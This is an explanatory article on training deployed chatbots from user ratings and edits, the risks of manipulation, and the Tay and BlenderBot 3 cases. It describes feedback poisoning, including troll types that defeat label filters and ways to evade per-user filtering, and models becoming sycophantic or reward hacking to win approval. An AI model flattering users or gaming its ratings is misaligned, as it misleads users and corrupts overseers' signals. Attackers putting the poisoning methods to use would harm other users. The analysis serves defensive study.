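# Updating deployed chatbots from user feedback in near real time, and the risk of manipulation

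## How a chatbot learns from its users' ratings and edits

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text a fragment at a time. Developers keep changing these models after release, partly in response to user feedback, which is any reaction from people using the product, from a click on a thumbs-down button to an irritated reply. Companies also pay raters to judge responses against written instructions. User feedback costs less and comes from real tasks, but the company does not choose the users and cannot be sure why they react as they do.

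Companies act on this feedback at very different speeds. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has updated some coding models every few hours, while the large general assistants change every few weeks or months. An update counts as near real time if it comes within hours of the feedback that caused it. The risk of manipulation may partly explain why the large assistants update more slowly. Users could vote dishonestly to plant something in the model, and a model could learn to win approval by flattering or misleading the people who rate it. Testing, cost and noisy ratings could also explain the slower pace. Each of these causes affects a particular stage of training.

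### What changes when a chatbot changes

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. A model with only this training can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and fragments of an almanac. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had gone through post-training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

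Post-training follows pre-training and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives scores. Post-training has taken much less computing than pre-training. For DeepSeek's R1 model, according to the RLHF Book, reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, against 2.8 million for pre-training its base model, though the share has been growing since. Lambert compares the pre-trained model to a racing car's chassis, which a team keeps all season while it reworks nearly everything else. Redoing only the post-training of OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average score on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48.

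ChatGPT follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the GPT-4o model in about a year, each with new post-training on top of a pre-trained base. Strictly, "base model" means this pre-trained core, but people who wonder why the base model does not learn from them as they type generally mean the shared model, the one set of weights that serves all users. User feedback acts mainly on the shared model's post-training, which changes far more often than its core. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights that developers can test and release.

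A chatbot's behavior can also change without any change to its weights. The developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation, which alters the product for everyone almost at once. When an update went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI revised the system prompt in one night, while going back to the earlier checkpoint took about 24 hours. Memory features store notes about one user and insert them into that person's later chats. A correction within a single conversation may well improve the next answer, but, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out, the improvement disappears once the feedback is no longer in the model's context.

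Writing such a correction into the shared weights would preserve it but also apply it to other users. A user who asks for shorter answers may want them only for the current task, or only on a phone. According to the same paper, some remarks provide no reliable basis for any lasting change. A developer who trains on feedback therefore has to decide both what each reaction means and how broadly to apply it.

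### What the products collect

User feedback includes explicit ratings, which are deliberate judgments, and implicit signals, which are behaviour that the developer interprets as a judgment. The table lists common forms of feedback and the training labels a developer can make from them.

| What the user does | Kind of feedback | Possible training label |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Explicit rating | One response, marked good or bad |
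| Adds a heart | Explicit rating | One response, marked good; no matching way to mark one bad |
| Picks one of two responses side by side | Explicit rating | A pair: one chosen, one rejected |
| Keeps or deletes the output | Implicit signal | One response, marked good or bad |
| Edits the output | Implicit signal | A pair: the edited text over the original |
| Asks for another attempt | Implicit signal | A weak mark against the first response |
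| Thanks, corrects or complains in the next message | Implicit signal | A score, or a description of what to fix |

A user's choice between two side-by-side responses can be close to arbitrary, even though it looks like the cleanest form of feedback. Lambert reproduces a pair that ChatGPT once offered him, in which the two responses had almost the same content. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is even less informative because it rates the whole response, and the developer has to guess the reason.

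A user's next message often explains what was right or wrong with a reply, and researchers have proposed several ways to use it. In *Learning through Discernment*, a 2026 paper on a small model that learns on the job, a language model reads each reaction and scores the attempt as 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (needs adjustment) or 0 (wrong), or marks it "unclear". The "unclear" option could often apply, because many messages contain neither praise nor blame. In the labelling guide in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), the first step is to decide whether a message contains any feedback, and there are separate tags for requests to continue or to clarify.

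*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that needs no scores or human labels. In its example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO, but gets a full sentence and complains. The method runs the model over its original response twice, with and without the complaint in view, and compares the probability of each token. Tokens that the complaint makes less likely count against the response, and tokens it makes more likely count in its favour. In this example, the extra words should become less likely, while "YES" should not. The method's weakness is that it relies on the model's own interpretation of the complaint, so a model that gives in to users who are wrong would train itself to give in more.

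A cruder method is to have a model write a new response that addresses the user's complaint, then train the chatbot on that response. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) tested this on conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. Its subtitle calls such feedback "noisy as a learning signal".

### What a rating permits

Rating a response can also change what the company may do with the conversation. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, consumers can opt out of having their chats used for training, but if they then rate a response, the entire conversation may still be used for training. xAI (2025), which develops the Grok chatbot, has a similar rule for voluntary feedback. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that when a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, the company stores the whole related conversation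 for up to five years. Anthropic detaches the conversation from the user's identity before using it, and may use it for training.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when a Gemini user submits feedback, Google also collects context that includes the last 24 hours of chats, even if the user has switched off the setting that keeps a record of activity. Trained staff review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years. Human reviewers of Gemini chats also write better responses, which give the model examples to imitate.

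Developers can mostly train on unrated chats too. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* describes a study which found that all six US developers it examined train on users' chats by default. Anthropic asked consumers to opt in until it changed its terms in 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Business customers are a large exception, and OpenAI excludes their data unless they opt in. The chats available for training therefore come disproportionately from consumers, and people who opt out for privacy are included only when they rate a response.

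A company that has permission to train on user feedback does not necessarily do so. Lambert notes that some companies use ratings only to compare models, and outsiders often cannot tell how a company uses the ratings from a given button.

### From preferences to a reward model

The best-known way to update a model's weights using people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce responses that people rate highly. The standard procedure dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and starts with a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

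First, the model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one. The comparison is useful for training even if all the responses contain errors, as long as one is better than the others.

The developer then trains a reward model on these choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with an altered final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. If responses A and B score rA and rB, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

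P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices more probable, by reducing the negative logarithm of P. If the reward model gives A a 73% chance and the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the scores barely need to change. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave them unchanged. A high score therefore means only "better than the alternatives people saw".

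The reward model is needed because the next step requires far more judgments than people could supply. The language model, called the policy in this role, writes new responses to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Lambert describes runs of thousands or even millions of batches, with an adjustment after each.

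Left alone, this process would push the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, including text that no longer reads as normal language. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the old model and charge the new one for departing from it. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the old one to write a given response, averaged over responses the new model writes. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this drift.

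Even with the penalty, a slight but consistent tilt toward flattery in the ratings can become a strong habit in the model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each response its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here β is the weight on the penalty. If a model was equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and the reward model scores the flattering one just 0.1 higher, the flattering answer will appear 73% of the time with β at 0.1 and 88% of the time with β at 0.05.

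### Learning from single thumbs

Preference pairs are hard to collect from a live product. A user who clicks thumbs-down on a recipe has seen only that one, so the developer doesn't know what the user would have thought of another. The developer can instead train a reward model to predict whether a user will give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, using labels that mark individual responses as good or bad.

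The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. In the simplified form that Hilel, Andreas and colleagues use in their 2025 paper *LLM Hypnosis*, the loss for one rated response is

loss = 1 − sigmoid( f × β × (s − z) ).

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term s is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. The reference point z is the same KL quantity as before, which measures the model's overall drift, and β again controls how closely the new model stays to the old one.

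Before training changes the model, s and z are both zero and every response has a loss of 0.5. If training then makes each token of a 500-token response with a thumbs-up 2% more likely, s rises to about 9.9. With β at 0.1 and z still near zero, the loss falls to 0.27. If the response had received a thumbs-down, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.73, and training would make the response less likely instead. If the model tries to reduce the loss on praised responses through a blunt change that affects its answers generally, the reference point z rises along with s and cancels the gain, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the praised responses.

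The full version of KTO also has separate weights for good and bad examples, which helps when one kind is scarce. When there is one good example for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each good one 10 to 15 times as heavily. They found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model could lose up to 90% of its good examples and still beat one trained on full pairs with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), a popular method that requires pairs. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The resulting Mistral model beat the reference answers in 63% of comparisons, against 60% for DPO. That gap is within the margin of error, so single labels probably did about as well as pairs. The labels came from existing research datasets, not from people clicking buttons in a product, who do so for less consistent reasons.

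KTO is somewhat tolerant of bad labels because its sigmoid flattens at both ends, so a response whose label strongly conflicts with the model's current behaviour has almost no effect on the weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage when the label is wrong, but acknowledge that it can also prevent the model from learning from hard but correctly labelled examples.

### Why freshness favours a short loop

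In a product, these steps form a loop. The developer deploys a checkpoint, collects users' reactions, turns them into labels, trains a candidate, checks it and releases it, then collects reactions to the new version. The checks commonly end with an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the candidate and others the current version. At this stage, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. User feedback can therefore affect both the training and the evaluation of a candidate, and a bias it introduces in training may also help the candidate pass the test.

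A slow feedback loop can make the data less useful, because the model may have changed since users rated it. On-policy data come from the same version of the model that is being trained. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for data from the current family of models, and that such data are particularly important for effective RLHF. For example, if an older version opened every answer with a long preamble and the new one does not, thumbs-down ratings of those preambles are of little use, and users have not yet rated the new version's own faults. A reward model can become outdated in the same way, because it learned to compare responses of a kind that the chatbot may no longer write.

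Some training algorithms can reuse responses written by an older version of the model. They weight each response by how much more likely the new model is to produce it than the old one was. As the two models diverge, these weights become more extreme, and a few responses can dominate an update. Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm for RLHF, reduces this problem by capping the weights, which also limits how much the old data can contribute.

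Purchased data easily become outdated. Lambert describes typical contracts in which rating companies deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks, on schedules fixed well ahead. A live product avoids this delay because users react to the version now in service. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that wider deployment produces a richer signal and therefore a better model, and that offline training alone cannot substitute for this. The argument is persuasive about the quantity and freshness of the data but weaker on their quality, because rapid updates leave less time for checks, and any fault the checks miss affects the responses that users rate in the next round.

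### Two kinds of manipulation

In the first kind, feedback poisoning, people give dishonest prompts or ratings to change what the model learns. Hilel and colleagues showed in experiments with KTO that a single user who can only write prompts and vote on answers can change the answers a model gives other people.

In the second kind, the model does the deceiving, and every vote may be sincere. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely whether or not it deserved the score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured reward in ways its developers did not intend. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, is the form most closely tied to ratings. OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". A model can become sycophantic without any plan to deceive, because people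 click thumbs-up somewhat more often when it agrees with them.

Poisoning and sycophancy call for different remedies. Against poisoning, a developer can look for suspicious accounts or limit how much any one person's votes count. Neither helps against sycophancy, which more votes from honest people may only reinforce. Lambert mentions one precaution from paid rating, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, which is to ask whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answer. A company that hires raters can give the two jobs to different people, but in a deployed chatbot the person who rates an answer is nearly always the person who asked.

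## Tay and BlenderBot 3: public chatbots among trolls

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a flippant teenager, on Twitter. The company withdrew it about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Chatbot developers still cite Tay as a warning about learning from the public, although nobody outside Microsoft knows how much of its behaviour came from learning. BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to the public in 2022, is much better documented. Meta's researchers measured how many of its users misbehaved and experimented with ways to learn from the other users.

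### Tay: an attack without a published mechanism

Microsoft's engineers trained Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). They expected it to learn more language patterns from the people it talked to. Microsoft's pitch was "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," as Ingram reported in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016). By the day after its launch, Tay had more than 50,000 followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016).

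A few hours after the release, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay was soon praising Hitler and denying the Holocaust.

Microsoft's explanation shifted over the next two days. On 24 March it told a reporter, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In another statement, quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), the company blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and did not mention learning. On 25 March Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised for a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not say how the attack worked, as PCWorld noted at the time, and Microsoft has never published an explanation of it.

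Tay had a "repeat after me" function, which made it post whatever a user dictated. A reporter for The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were produced this way (the article is archived in the AI Incident Database). Repeating a sentence requires no learning and changes nothing for the next user. Coca-Cola had run into the same problem a year earlier, when Gawker Media staff got its promotional bot to tweet passages from *Mein Kampf*.

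Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, argued on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) that the root cause was poor software testing. In his view, "repeat after me" was a scripted rule that Microsoft should have removed before the launch. *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, relays his conclusion that the rule came from ALICE, an open-source library of scripted chatbot replies, or something similar. This is a plausible inference from Tay's tweets, but Microsoft has not confirmed it.

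Tay also wrote offensive posts that users had not dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum treats this as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. That may be right, but Tay's original training text also came from the public, and at least one commentator at the time blamed Microsoft for filtering it badly. To determine which source was responsible, an investigator would have to ask the pre-launch version of Tay the same question.

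The poisoning explanation has nevertheless become semi-official. In 2020 Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE released a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, announced in Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). According to the "Tay Poisoning" entry on the catalogue's *Case Studies Page*, Twitter users exploited a feedback loop and poisoned the bot's training data. Microsoft staff may have known this from the inside, but the entry cites only Lee's apology, which doesn't describe such a loop.

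Tay is therefore good evidence that a public chatbot will attract organised abuse within hours, but it is weak evidence about how that abuse affects a model's weights. At the time, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested a list of banned terms and human moderators for the first few days. These measures would have helped in either case.

### BlenderBot 3: learning in batches

Meta launched BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022 as a research demonstration for adults in the United States. It was a language model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that could search the internet and store notes about a conversation. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue for involving the public because conversations with paid crowdworkers are unlikely to match what ordinary users want to talk about. They also acknowledge that some users would be hostile, and give Tay as the example.

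The report's title describes an agent that "continually\* learns", but a footnote explains that training would take place in large successive batches and that "the model is not updated online". A troll could therefore influence only a later version, and only after Meta's researchers had a chance to inspect the data.

Meta also required users to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose, according to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022). A safety classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, checked each reply, and a stock response replaced any reply it labeled unsafe. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Meta (2022) asked those who chose thumbs-down for a reason, such as the message being off-topic, nonsensical or rude.

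The bot still produced offensive replies, and the press noticed within days. Fortune (2022) reported that Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, called some of the replies "painful" but defended the project. Pineau wrote that the demonstration had collected 70,000 conversations by the Monday after the launch.

### How the public behaved

The fullest account of the data is *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), which analyses 227,637 conversations from BlenderBot 3's launch to 17 November 2022. Almost a third of users rated at least one message, but they liked only about 2.3% of the bot's messages and disliked about 2.2%, leaving more than 95% without an explicit rating.

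Xu and colleagues round the share of adversarial conversations to about 30%. They counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which gives 60,128 conversations, or 26%. They call this threshold fairly arbitrary. Lowering it to 2% raises the share to 42%, and lowering it to 1% raises the share to 47%. Some of the people in these conversations were testing the bot's limits and others were simply abusive, but the classifier cannot distinguish between them.

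The share also depends on the setting, so a developer can't use the level of trolling in one product to predict the level in another. Before the launch, Meta tested the bot on a small group of people who came through advertisements, and saw far less hostility. After the press coverage, many users wanted to argue about politics or Meta and its chief executive. Xiaoice, a chatbot that Microsoft ran in China before Tay, had reportedly held some 40 million conversations without a major incident.

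Hostile conversation was a poor predictor of dishonest rating. People rated the bot's messages less often in adversarial conversations, where they liked 1.5% and disliked 1.6%, than in standard ones, where they liked 2.6% and disliked 2.4%. To check whether users' ratings were accurate, Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge each sampled message and took the majority verdict.

| User's reaction to the bot's message | Share that crowdworkers judged good |
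|---|---|
| Liked | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Disliked, other reason | 70.5% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Disliked as off-topic | 38.4% |

A thumbs-up added little information, because crowdworkers also approved of most unrated messages. A thumbs-down was more informative, but crowdworkers still approved of about half of the messages that users disliked, when each reason for disliking a message is weighted by its frequency. Those thumbs-down ratings weren't necessarily wrong, because the users knew what they had wanted from the bot, while the crowdworkers were judging someone else's conversation. Xu and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign of how hard such judgments are.

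The ratings from adversarial conversations were somewhat less reliable. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages that users liked in these conversations, compared with 92% in standard ones. But when users marked messages as off-topic or nonsensical, crowdworkers agreed with them slightly more often in adversarial conversations than in standard ones. Users may insult a chatbot and still rate its messages honestly, and Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from hostile users was probably genuine.

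### SafetyMix: telling helpers from trolls

Real deployment data are hard to use for testing a filter because nobody knows for certain which users are lying. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, therefore built SafetyMix, an artificial test in which they knew who was lying. The task was to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using examples that users had supplied and labelled. The researchers took real messages with reliable labels, divided them among imaginary users with about ten messages each, and corrupted the labels of some users. Each training set had only 200 messages, so bad labels could noticeably harm the classifier.

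Honest users, or helpers, submitted ordinary messages with correct labels. With helpers alone, the classifier had an error rate of 4% on a clean set of 1,000 messages. This rate gives equal weight to safe and unsafe messages, so pure guessing would score 50%. Ju and colleagues then replaced half of the users with one kind of troll at a time:

- Standard trolls submitted ordinary messages and reversed the label 80% of the time.
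- Master trolls did the same with difficult messages, such as insults that contain no rude words.
- Lazy trolls mostly chose labels at random.
- Safe trolls marked everything as safe, and unsafe trolls marked everything as unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls submitted only difficult unsafe messages and always marked them as safe.

Standard trolls did the most harm, raising the error rate from 4% to 31%. When the researchers used their knowledge of which users were trolls to remove every troll example, the rate fell to 8%. It stayed above 4% because removing the trolls also removed half of the users, which left the classifier with less to learn from. A practical filter has to find the trolls without knowing in advance who they are.

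Filtering by example splits the data into several parts. The developer trains a model on all the parts except one, uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeats this until every example has a prediction. The filter then deletes any example whose label contradicts the prediction. This reduced the error rate with standard trolls to 19%.

Filtering by user relies on the same predictions but judges people instead of single examples. One contradiction could be an honest slip or a mistake by the model, but if a person contradicts the model in seven cases out of ten, bad faith or carelessness is a likelier explanation. The filter deletes everything from users whose share of contradictions exceeds a threshold. Used alone, it was too blunt and left the error rate at 23%, partly because even a troll who reverses 80% of labels gets the others right. The best method removed the worst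 users entirely, then deleted suspect examples from everyone else, which brought the error rate down to 12%.

| Kind of troll (half of all users) | No filter | By example | By user and example | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
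| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, the combined filter caught 83% of the troll examples, compared with 68% for filtering by example. About 54% of what it deleted came from trolling, so it also discarded much honest feedback. When all the users were honest, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

Gaslight trolls defeated every filter, and most filters gave worse results than no filter at all. The model that checks the labels is trained on the same user-submitted data. In this test the helpers submitted only ordinary messages, so every veiled insult in the data came from a troll and was labelled "safe", and the model learned to give them that label. The labels it marked as wrong usually came from honest users. Filtering by example caught just 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71% of what it deleted was not trolling.

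Poor detection can't be the whole explanation, though. Filtering by user alone found 63% of the gaslight examples without deleting any honest ones, but the error rate still rose to 38%. Ju and colleagues suggest that having so many examples labeled safe adds to the difficulty.

This kind of filter compares users with one another, so it needs honest users who cover the same subjects as the trolls. An attacker can exploit this by picking an obscure subject that few honest users cover, and the same weakness matters when attackers use votes to manipulate modern language models. To filter by user, the developer must also know which ratings come from the same person. A troll with many accounts could spread the contradictions across them so that no single account crosses the threshold.

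Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. A filter that considered each user's other messages again did better than one that judged every message separately. But the task was to find poor or abusive messages, so the result provides little evidence about dishonest ratings. The researchers also did not study repeated rounds of training, in which errors missed in one round could grow or fade in the next.

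### BlenderBot 3x: what the feedback was worth

Xu and colleagues used the deployment data to build an improved model, BlenderBot 3x. They began with a reward model, which sorted messages into good and bad, and compared four sources of training labels for it:

| Labels used to train the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings, unfiltered | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, filtered by user | 82.0% |
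| Paid annotations | 88.8% |
| Paid annotations and filtered ratings | 89.2% |

The paid annotations worked better than the user ratings, even though there were only 22,928 annotations and 94,428 ratings. In another comparison, a reward model trained on 1,931 paid annotations and no user ratings reached 82.5%. Once the researchers had about 8,000 annotations, adding the user ratings made almost no difference.

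The comparison is somewhat unfair to the users, because the test consisted of messages on which three paid annotators had agreed. This gave an advantage to a reward model that had learned from similar annotators. Even so, filtering improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points. If the filter caught most of the dishonest ratings, then dishonesty explains little of the gap between users and annotators, which comes mostly from ordinary disagreement and carelessness.

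Xu and colleagues then tried several ways of changing the chatbot itself, using a smaller version with 3 billion parameters. They used the reward model to estimate the percentage of its replies that were good. The original scored 83.3%. Training it to imitate users' messages, which is close to Microsoft's stated plan for Tay, lowered the score to 79.0%. A drop was to be expected, since crowdworkers judged a third of the users' messages to be bad.

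Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the score to 85.1%, but made the replies less similar to model answers written by experts. A reward model trained on the same ratings worked better. It labelled all of the bot's messages, including the vast majority that no user had rated, and training on those labels raised the score to 89.5%. The best reward model, which also used paid annotations and safety data, raised it to 90.4%. These scores probably overstate how well the best method worked, because the same reward model was used to train the chatbot and to score its replies. However, the replies also became more similar to the experts' answers.

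The researchers used a method called Cringe loss to train the chatbot on both good and bad replies. The method trains the chatbot to imitate the good ones. For each token of a bad reply, it picks another token to which the chatbot assigns a high probability at that point and trains the chatbot to prefer it. This makes the bad reply less likely without anyone having to write a better one.

Training on the reward model's labels raised the small model's ratings but did not make it safer. In the most hostile conversations, 59.8% of its replies were safe, compared with 64.2% for the original model. Xu and colleagues had to teach safety separately, by adding examples in which the bot answers a hostile message with a polite change of subject. When these examples all used the same stock phrase, the bot began to change the subject in harmless conversations too, and its quality score fell to 39.7%.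 Varying the phrase and training the bot not to use it in harmless conversations brought the quality score back up to 90.4%, while 99.6% of replies to the most hostile users were safe.

For the full 175-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran three rounds of training. They discarded positive examples from any user whose conversations had drawn unsafe messages. Between rounds, they reviewed the errors and found that the reward model overlooked repeated phrases and missing punctuation, so they added handwritten rules to catch these faults. An automatic loop running every few hours would not have paused for this review, and the chatbot might have gone on learning from replies that the reward model had wrongly approved.

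Crowdworkers then compared the old and new models on a sample of 213 conversations. They judged 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good. That share rose to 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after the successive rounds. The researchers had chosen conversations with safe content for this test, so it measures ordinary quality, not resistance to trolls.

Over 957 conversations with the public, users liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages, against 2.12% for the old model, and disliked 1.40%, against 1.63%. Crowdworkers found less nonsense and repetition in the new model. Live users complained of both slightly more often than with the old model, but these complaints were too rare to show a clear difference.

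BlenderBot 3x learned from conversations held between August and November 2022, and Xu and colleagues described it in June 2023, nearly seven months after the last of those conversations. This gap is a poor guide to how quickly a chatbot can be updated, because the research project had no product to ship and some of the time must have gone into writing the paper. Defence against trolls was only part of the work. The filters ran automatically, but people had to annotate almost 23,000 messages, compare training methods, inspect the errors after a round and judge the results.

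## ChatGPT's release cycle: why updates take weeks or months

Commercial assistants change faster than BlenderBot did, but still slowly compared with a coding model that learns within hours. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o about ten weeks apart, the last in April 2025. In 2026 it changed ChatGPT's everyday model about every five weeks. The risk of dishonest votes and flattering models could be one reason for the wait, but OpenAI writes more about other reasons in its documents.

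### The pace in 2026

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes to its models by date, and its *ChatGPT release notes* cover the whole product. The table follows the model that answers ordinary chats and leaves out specialised reasoning and coding models. Its last row comes from *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects software companies' announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the everyday chat model | Days since previous row |
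|---|---|---|
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant: calmer tone, important information first | – |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant launched: fewer needless caveats and dead ends | 21 |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant: fewer teasers at the end of answers | 13 |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant: shorter answers with fewer bullet points | 73 |
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, retuned for chat, for paying users; GPT-5.6 Luna for free users | 70 |
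| 7 October | GPT-6 launched in chat | 62 |
| 29 October | GPT-6, mainly for free users: more concise, less flattering | 22 |

GPT-5.5 Instant launched at some point during the 73-day gap, bringing the total to eight changes in 261 days. The comparison with GPT-4o is rough because the 2026 list includes both new models and small style adjustments.

OpenAI rarely says whether an update changed the model's weights, but it labelled a January change to GPT-5.2's personality as a system prompt update. The February and May updates also applied to the API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. The API does not use ChatGPT's system prompt, so these two updates probably changed the weights.

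The role of user feedback is equally unclear. OpenAI says in its note on GPT-5.3 Instant that the model "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. That could mean that OpenAI trained the model on ratings, or that staff read complaints and chose new targets. The teasers that OpenAI reduced in March included phrases like "You'll never believe…". A model might learn to use such phrases if its reward depended on keeping people in the conversation, but OpenAI did not explain where they came from.

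### Weekly updates at xAI and Anthropic

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has promised a much faster schedule for Grok. According to *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on the blog of the retailer BASENOR, Musk asked users of the Grok 4.20 beta for feedback and confirmed in March 2026 that upgrades would be weekly. The beta opened on 17 February, and Beta 2 followed two weeks later.

xAI's technical documents do not establish that these upgrades were new weights trained on user feedback. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", and the human part could come from users, paid raters or both. The card also mentions data from the live product, which xAI used in teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, but it does not describe a weekly cycle. A weekly upgrade could equally be a new system prompt, a better search tool or a repaired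 bug.

CBS News reported that after Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI credited the millions of users on X with helping it to "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". This earlier statement also leaves it unclear how xAI uses feedback, because users can help a developer by pointing out faults even if it never trains on their ratings.

Later documents call the company SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* list Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, Grok 4.6 on 12 August (35 days later) and Grok 4.7 on 21 September (40 days later). As of 13 November, they listed no newer main model. The notes are incomplete. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, mentions a Grok 4.3 that they do not list. They may omit other updates too.

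Musk's public statements are an unreliable guide to how a release was trained. In June 2026 he announced that models "completely trained from scratch" would arrive every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), but SpaceXAI's disclosure describes August's Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuned Grok 4.5. The disclosure also confirms that the company trains on users' interactions with Grok, and says the model is "continuously refined on new data" without giving an interval. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) attributes the improvement to curated data, examples written by Grok 4.5 and reinforcement learning on long tasks, and does not mention ratings. Weekly training on user feedback is therefore possible but unconfirmed.

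Anthropic did train on human feedback at roughly that pace in 2022. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. About once a week, the researchers added the new choices to the old ones, trained a new reward model and chatbot, and gave that chatbot to the crowdworkers. Each chatbot wrote better replies than the last, so the new comparisons trained the reward model to distinguish good replies from very good ones, where it had been least reliable. When the researchers held the amount of data constant, people preferred the chatbot trained partly on these newer comparisons.

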